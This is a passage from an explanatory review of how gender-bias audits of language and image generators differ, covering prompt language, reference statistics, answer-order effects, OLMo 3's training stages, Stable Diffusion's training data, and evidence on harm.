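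The language of the prompt made a large difference. English prompts about Indians, Kenyans and Nigerians produced small shifts that could be due to chance. The shift was four to six times as large in Hindi and Yoruba and about twice as large in Swahili, but there was no effect in Hausa. An auditor who tested only in English would have missed most of the shift.

So elicitation can move a result by about 20 points without any change to the model. But it doesn't fully explain why the audits disagree, because OLMo 3's stories are also generated text and have too many women. Kazemi and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the prompts use different roles, nationalities and languages, and because researchers read gender from the text in different ways. They cite van der Linden and colleagues' audit once as showing too many women and once as consistent with a shift towards men. Both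 readings are defensible because the direction of the gap in that audit depends on the model and the occupation.

### Whether the survey can stand in for official figures

Kazemi and colleagues checked the 695 respondents' beliefs about the 12 occupations against official statistics. In the United States, the correlation with the Bureau of Labor Statistics figures was 0.95. In India, the correlation with the Periodic Labour Force Survey was 0.42 overall, 0.89 for five formal jobs (doctor, teacher, legislator, secretary and engineer) and about zero for informal jobs.

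The researchers blame under-counting in the official survey, but respondents' beliefs may also be wrong. The researchers recruited them through Facebook advertisements, which tend to reach younger, more urban and more educated people, who may know little about who grows food in a village. Either problem would produce a low correlation, so the result doesn't show which source is closer to the truth.

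The samples are also small. A correlation of 0.89 across only five jobs has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.04 to 0.99. The American result comes from 30 people. Only 47 people answered in Hausa, and 23% of them were women. Kenya and Nigeria had no comparable official data, so nobody can run the same check there.

### Answer order in older models

A model's answers to direct questions can reflect the layout of the question instead of the model's associations. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) put 25 multiple-choice questions from the 2019 American Community Survey to 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. It recorded the probability that each model assigned to each answer letter, and compared the results with the records of about 3.2 million respondents.

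Every model showed a substantial bias linked to the letter A. In the paper's illustration, the question is whether a person gave birth in the past year. The model gives A a probability of 82% when A means "yes" and 80% when A means "no". Averaging over the two orders gives about 52% for "yes", although nearly everyone in the real survey answers "no".

After Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged over the possible orders of the answer options, the models without instruction training gave almost equal weight to every option. Models with instruction training varied more but were generally no closer to the real population. GPT-4 came closest, but it was nearer to the census data than to equal weights on only 6 of the 25 questions.

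This problem can be hard to see in questions about sex, because close to half the population is women and a model that answers at random looks accurate. Reversing the order of "male" and "female" could make GPT-2 seem to represent a population with far too many women. These models are several generations old, but an audit that offers a fixed list of answers should still test every order. Kazemi and colleagues used free-text answers instead of lettered options, but their direct prompt always listed men first. If that order pushed the answers towards men, the true shift between answering and writing is larger than they reported.

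### The training stages of OLMo 3

Training is the next possible explanation. OLMo 3's developer publishes the model as it stood after each stage of training, so Gadhia and colleagues could see when the surplus of women grew. They used 15 occupations and four versions of the model:

- **Base:** the original model, which continues a text.
- **Supervised fine-tuning:** the base model after training on examples of instructions and good responses.
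- **Preference training:** the next version, trained on pairs of answers of which one is marked as better.
- **Reinforcement learning:** the final version, trained on tasks whose answers a program can check.

The odds of a female character rose at every stage. The last column shows what the increases would mean if the base model had written about equal numbers of women and men:

| Version | Odds of a female character, relative to base | 95% confidence interval | Female share from a 50% start |
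|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.31 | 1.72–3.11 | 70% |
| Preference training | 2.77 | 1.65–4.65 | 73% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.14 | 2.14–4.62 | 76% |

Gadhia and colleagues then looked for the cause in the fine-tuning data, about 2.1 million pairs of instructions and responses. Female words such as "she" and "woman" were 7.7% more common than male ones. If the stories had followed that ratio, a female share of 50% would have risen only to about 52%. Mentions of the 15 occupations mostly referred to men, which should have lowered the female share.

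This is good evidence that the surplus isn't a simple copy of the words in the fine-tuning data, but that data could still be the cause. A few thousand short stories about women could matter more than millions of pronouns elsewhere. The count also leaves out the preference pairs, which may have rewarded stories about women.

The largest increase, from 1 to 2.31, could be due to the change in training, a change in prompt, or both. The base model can't follow instructions, so it received a first-person description to continue, while the later versions received an instruction to write a narrative. The prompt was of the same kind for the rise from 2.31 to 3.14, but that rise is smaller and the confidence intervals overlap.

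Even before the later training, the base model wrote about women more often than their official share would predict for nearly all of the 84 job titles the researchers considered. The stereotypes also remained, which shows that a model can overrepresent women overall and still treat jobs in a highly stereotyped way. Compared with artists, the odds of a female character were about eight times as high for secretaries and less than a hundredth as high for carpenters.

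### Training data as the baseline

For image generators, the shortage of women could come straight from the pictures used in training. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, checked this for two early versions of Stable Diffusion, whose developers trained them on captioned web pictures from a public collection called LAION. For each of 62 occupations, the researchers generated 500 pictures with each of four prompts. They compared these with 500 training pictures whose captions named the occupation, using this measure:

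amplification = |women in output − 50| − |women in training pictures − 50|

Women were 10% of the engineers in the output and 25% of those in the training pictures. These shares are 40 and 25 points from an even split, so the amplification was 15 points. The average across occupations was 12.57 points, excluding those that were mostly male in one set and mostly female in the other.

Seshadri and colleagues argue that this comparison is unfair. More than half the captions stated the person's gender, and they were more likely to state it when that gender was unusual for the job. A gender word appeared in 68% of the captions for female mechanics but 30% of those for male mechanics. The test prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", never stated a gender. Among engineers whose captions also had no gender word, women made up 10%, the same share as in the model's output.

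The average amplification shrank as the researchers made the captions and prompts more alike (results for version 1.4):

| Comparison | Amplification |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 points |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 points |
| Captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 points |
| Both restrictions | 4.35 points |
| Training captions reused as prompts | 0.68 points |

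The last figure makes the model look slightly better than it should, because a caption with the words "female mechanic" specifies the gender to draw. For captions without gender words, the result was 2.05 points. Most of the apparent amplification therefore reflects the choice of training pictures, although a small part remains.

The same reasoning can be applied to a gap from official figures. If *m* is the female share in the output, *t* the share in the training pictures and *r* the reference figure, then:

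*m* − *r* = (*m* − *t*) + (*t* − *r*)

The first part of the gap is what the model added, and the second is what the data already contained. Women are 17.3% of American engineers in the 2025 figures, so an output of 10% is 7.3 points too low. If all the training pictures are counted, the split is −15 + 7.7, which means that women's share was higher in the data than in the workforce and the model lowered it. If only the pictures whose captions lack gender words are counted, the split is 0 − 7.3, which means that the model reproduced the share in its data. An auditor who has only the official figure can't tell these two accounts apart.

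One could object that the pictures captioned "female engineer" were also in the training data, and that a better model would have learned from them what engineers look like. Seshadri and colleagues explain why the model draws so few women, but a user who types "an engineer" still gets women in only 10% of the pictures.

Later research supports a large role for the data but doesn't settle how much the model adds. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) labelled the people in almost 200 million regions of LAION pictures. It found that how often a word appeared with pictures of women or men accounted for about 64% of the variation in gender across the categories that Stable Diffusion drew. The rest could come from indirect associations, more complicated patterns in the data or amplification by the model. Like a correlation, the 64% doesn't measure how large the model's gender gaps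 are compared with those in the data.

Generation settings can also increase or reduce bias. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) showed this in *How I Met Your Bias* by keeping trained image generators fixed and changing only how they turned random noise into a picture, for example how closely they followed the prompt or how much fresh noise they added along the way. A company could therefore worsen a gap through settings it chose for speed or picture quality, without retraining the model.

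*How far can bias go?* (2024) compared the output of an earlier language model, OLMo 7B, with its training text. The base model's gender shares followed those in the text closely, but it produced a smaller share of women in every occupation. This doesn't contradict the surplus of women in OLMo 3, which was measured against the workforce rather than the training text.

Gendered mentions in text don't give a headcount of workers, or even of all the workers the text describes, because writers mention gender for some workers and not others. Ju and colleagues found that Reddit users mention gender more often, with both "male" and "female", for jobs that mostly women do (a correlation of 0.49), so counts of gendered mentions give extra weight to those jobs. In the LAION captions, by contrast, gender words often marked exceptions, such as female mechanics.

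### Other reference points

Official figures and training data are two of several things with which a researcher can compare a model. Each supports a different claim:

| Reference point | Claim it can support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Official statistics | The output misstates who does the job | Don't show the cause |
| Public perception | The output is more stereotyped than people's beliefs | Beliefs may be wrong |
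| Films and television | The output resembles existing entertainment | Entertainment has its own bias |
| Online images | The output is worse than an ordinary image search | The model may have trained on the same images |
| Training data | The model added to the imbalance | Often secret, and the result depends on which examples count |
| Equal numbers | The output favours one gender | Ignores the workforce |

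Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, put several of these on one scale, from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men). In August 2020, they collected the top 100 Google Images results for each of 3,495 occupations and social roles. For the 685 occupations they could match to official data, the average was 0.15 in the images and 0.08 in the labour figures. These averages correspond to 57.5% men in the images and 54% in the workforce, a difference of 3.5 percentage points.

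Gupta and Brown's gaps of 20 to 31 points are far larger. The two studies used different occupations, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that Stable Diffusion showed far fewer women than an ordinary image search would.

Guilbeault and colleagues also used word vectors to measure gender associations in news text. For the same 685 occupations, the average association was about 0, less male than either the images or the workforce. This fits the general pattern of image models showing more men than text models do. But the researchers set the ends of the text scale at the most female and most male categories, so 0 doesn't mean equal numbers of women and men, and this average can't explain a surplus of women.

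Across 2,986 categories, the images were only 0.025 more male on this scale than people's judgements, or about one percentage point. A model that matches public perception could therefore still show too few women compared with the workforce.

Entertainment is further from official figures. In a content analysis that Kazemi and colleagues cite, women were 29.6% of the doctors on American prime-time television, compared with about 40% of American doctors in the 2025 figures. A model that wrote television scripts with 30% female doctors would match the genre but be about ten points short of the workforce. Kazemi and colleagues think the male shift in their generated media reflects such sources. UlizaLlama3, the only one of their models whose characters became more female, had extra training on conversations mostly with pregnant women and new mothers, which supports the idea that training material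 matters.

Some comparisons don't use occupations. *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms* searched Google for the word "person" in 37 countries, using each country's main local language. It then compared the mix of women and men in the first 100 pictures with each country's gender equality score. This avoids grammatical gender in job titles, but the score doesn't give a percentage of women that the pictures should match.

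### Results that would point to the model

A researcher can combine these comparisons to find where a gap enters. Suppose that two generators each draw women in 8% of their pictures of surgeons, and that the shares elsewhere are:

| Women among surgeons | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| Official figure | 25.9% | 25.9% |
| Online images | 20% | 20% |
| Training pictures with captions like the prompt | 9% | 24% |
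| Output | 8% | 8% |

Generator A's pictures show nearly the same share of women as its training pictures, so the obvious remedy is to change the training pictures or their captions. Generator B's pictures show a much smaller share of women than its training pictures, so the cause is probably the training method or the generation settings. If the gap persists across several prompt wordings, languages and settings, the most likely source is the trained model itself. If it appears only after one training stage, the developers know which stage to examine.

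The distinction matters much less to someone who uses the generators, since both produce the same pictures. Knowing that generator A copied its training data helps an engineer diagnose the gap, but the company that built the generator also chose that data. Copying is therefore a poor defence if the company says its pictures represent real surgeons.

Outside researchers usually can't make the diagnosis for commercial models because the companies keep their training data secret. They can still test whether a model meets a standard the user states. Kazemi and colleagues added an instruction to match the actual demographics of people doing the work in the named country. This didn't reliably bring any of the eight models closer to the survey of people's beliefs. Repeating the test with official figures as the standard would be more informative. The user has asked for the workforce as it is, so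 a large gap would be a clear failure to follow the request.

Two other instructions led most of the models to overrepresent women relative to the survey. The first asked for a balanced mix of genders, and the second told the models not to default to a male main character. The correlation between GPT-5.1's characters and the survey fell from 0.45 to −0.22 with the first instruction and to −0.09 with the second. These results are worse if the survey is the standard, but someone who wants equal numbers of men and women in every job wouldn't expect a positive correlation.

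### Whether a gap predicts harm

A gap can be real, large and caused by the model but do little harm, and a system that treats women badly can have only a small gap. The best evidence that pictures influence people comes from experiments with image search, not AI output.

In an experiment by Guilbeault and colleagues, 423 Americans searched Google and then rated which gender they associated with various occupations. Those who searched for images of occupations gave more strongly gendered ratings than those who searched for news text about them or a control group that looked up unrelated things such as apples. The difference was 0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1. Three days later, only the image group still showed significantly more implicit bias than the control group on a test of how quickly people associate men with science and women with the liberal arts. The researchers call their results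 on implicit bias suggestive.

This experiment shows that pictures can strengthen gender associations, but it doesn't show that larger gaps from official figures do more damage. It compared the effect of images with that of text or no relevant material, and didn't vary how far the images departed from the workforce. Pictures that matched the official figures exactly might also have strengthened people's associations.

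The earlier image-search study by Kay and colleagues is more direct because it varied the gender mix. It found that viewers gave the pictures a 7% weight, so someone who thought women were 25.9% of surgeons and then saw a page where 8% were women would lower their estimate by only about 1.3 points. Repeated exposure could have a larger effect, but the experiment didn't test it.

User complaints are also a poor guide to harm. *Representativeness and face-ism*, a study of gender bias in image search, cites evidence that people with sexist attitudes are less likely to notice when results are biased. The users most likely to accept a distorted picture may therefore be less likely to report it.

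Measuring the share of women misses some harms. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) found that online images show women as younger than men, although US census data show no systematic age difference between them in the workforce. A generator could match the official share of women in every job and still show them as younger than men.

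They also studied hiring in June 2024 by having ChatGPT write nearly 40,000 CVs for 54 occupations and then score them out of 100. On average, it made applicants with women's names 1.6 years younger than those with men's names and gave them 0.9 years less experience. Scores rose with age, by 0.04 points a year more for men than for women, or about 1.2 points more over 30 years. Older men received the highest scores, but young women scored higher than young men. Nobody could have predicted this pattern from a single figure for the share of women.

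Gadhia and colleagues cite an audit in which commercial models consistently favoured women when ranking CVs, but describe the evidence on such hiring tasks as conflicting. Kazemi and colleagues cite research that found no correlation between the results of simple bias tests in English and those of tests closer to real use. A surplus of women in a model's stories is therefore weak evidence that it would favour women for a job.

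Gadhia and colleagues found that when the prompt stated the character's gender, each stage of later training made OLMo 3's stories about men more varied in content than the base model's. For women, the increase was much smaller after the first stage and not statistically significant after the other two. A count of female characters would not show this difference, even if it matched the official figure.

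None of these experiments tracked people's career choices or real hiring decisions. Anyone claiming that a model harms applicants should test hiring decisions directly, for example by giving the model CVs that are identical except for a woman's or man's name and comparing whom it recommends.
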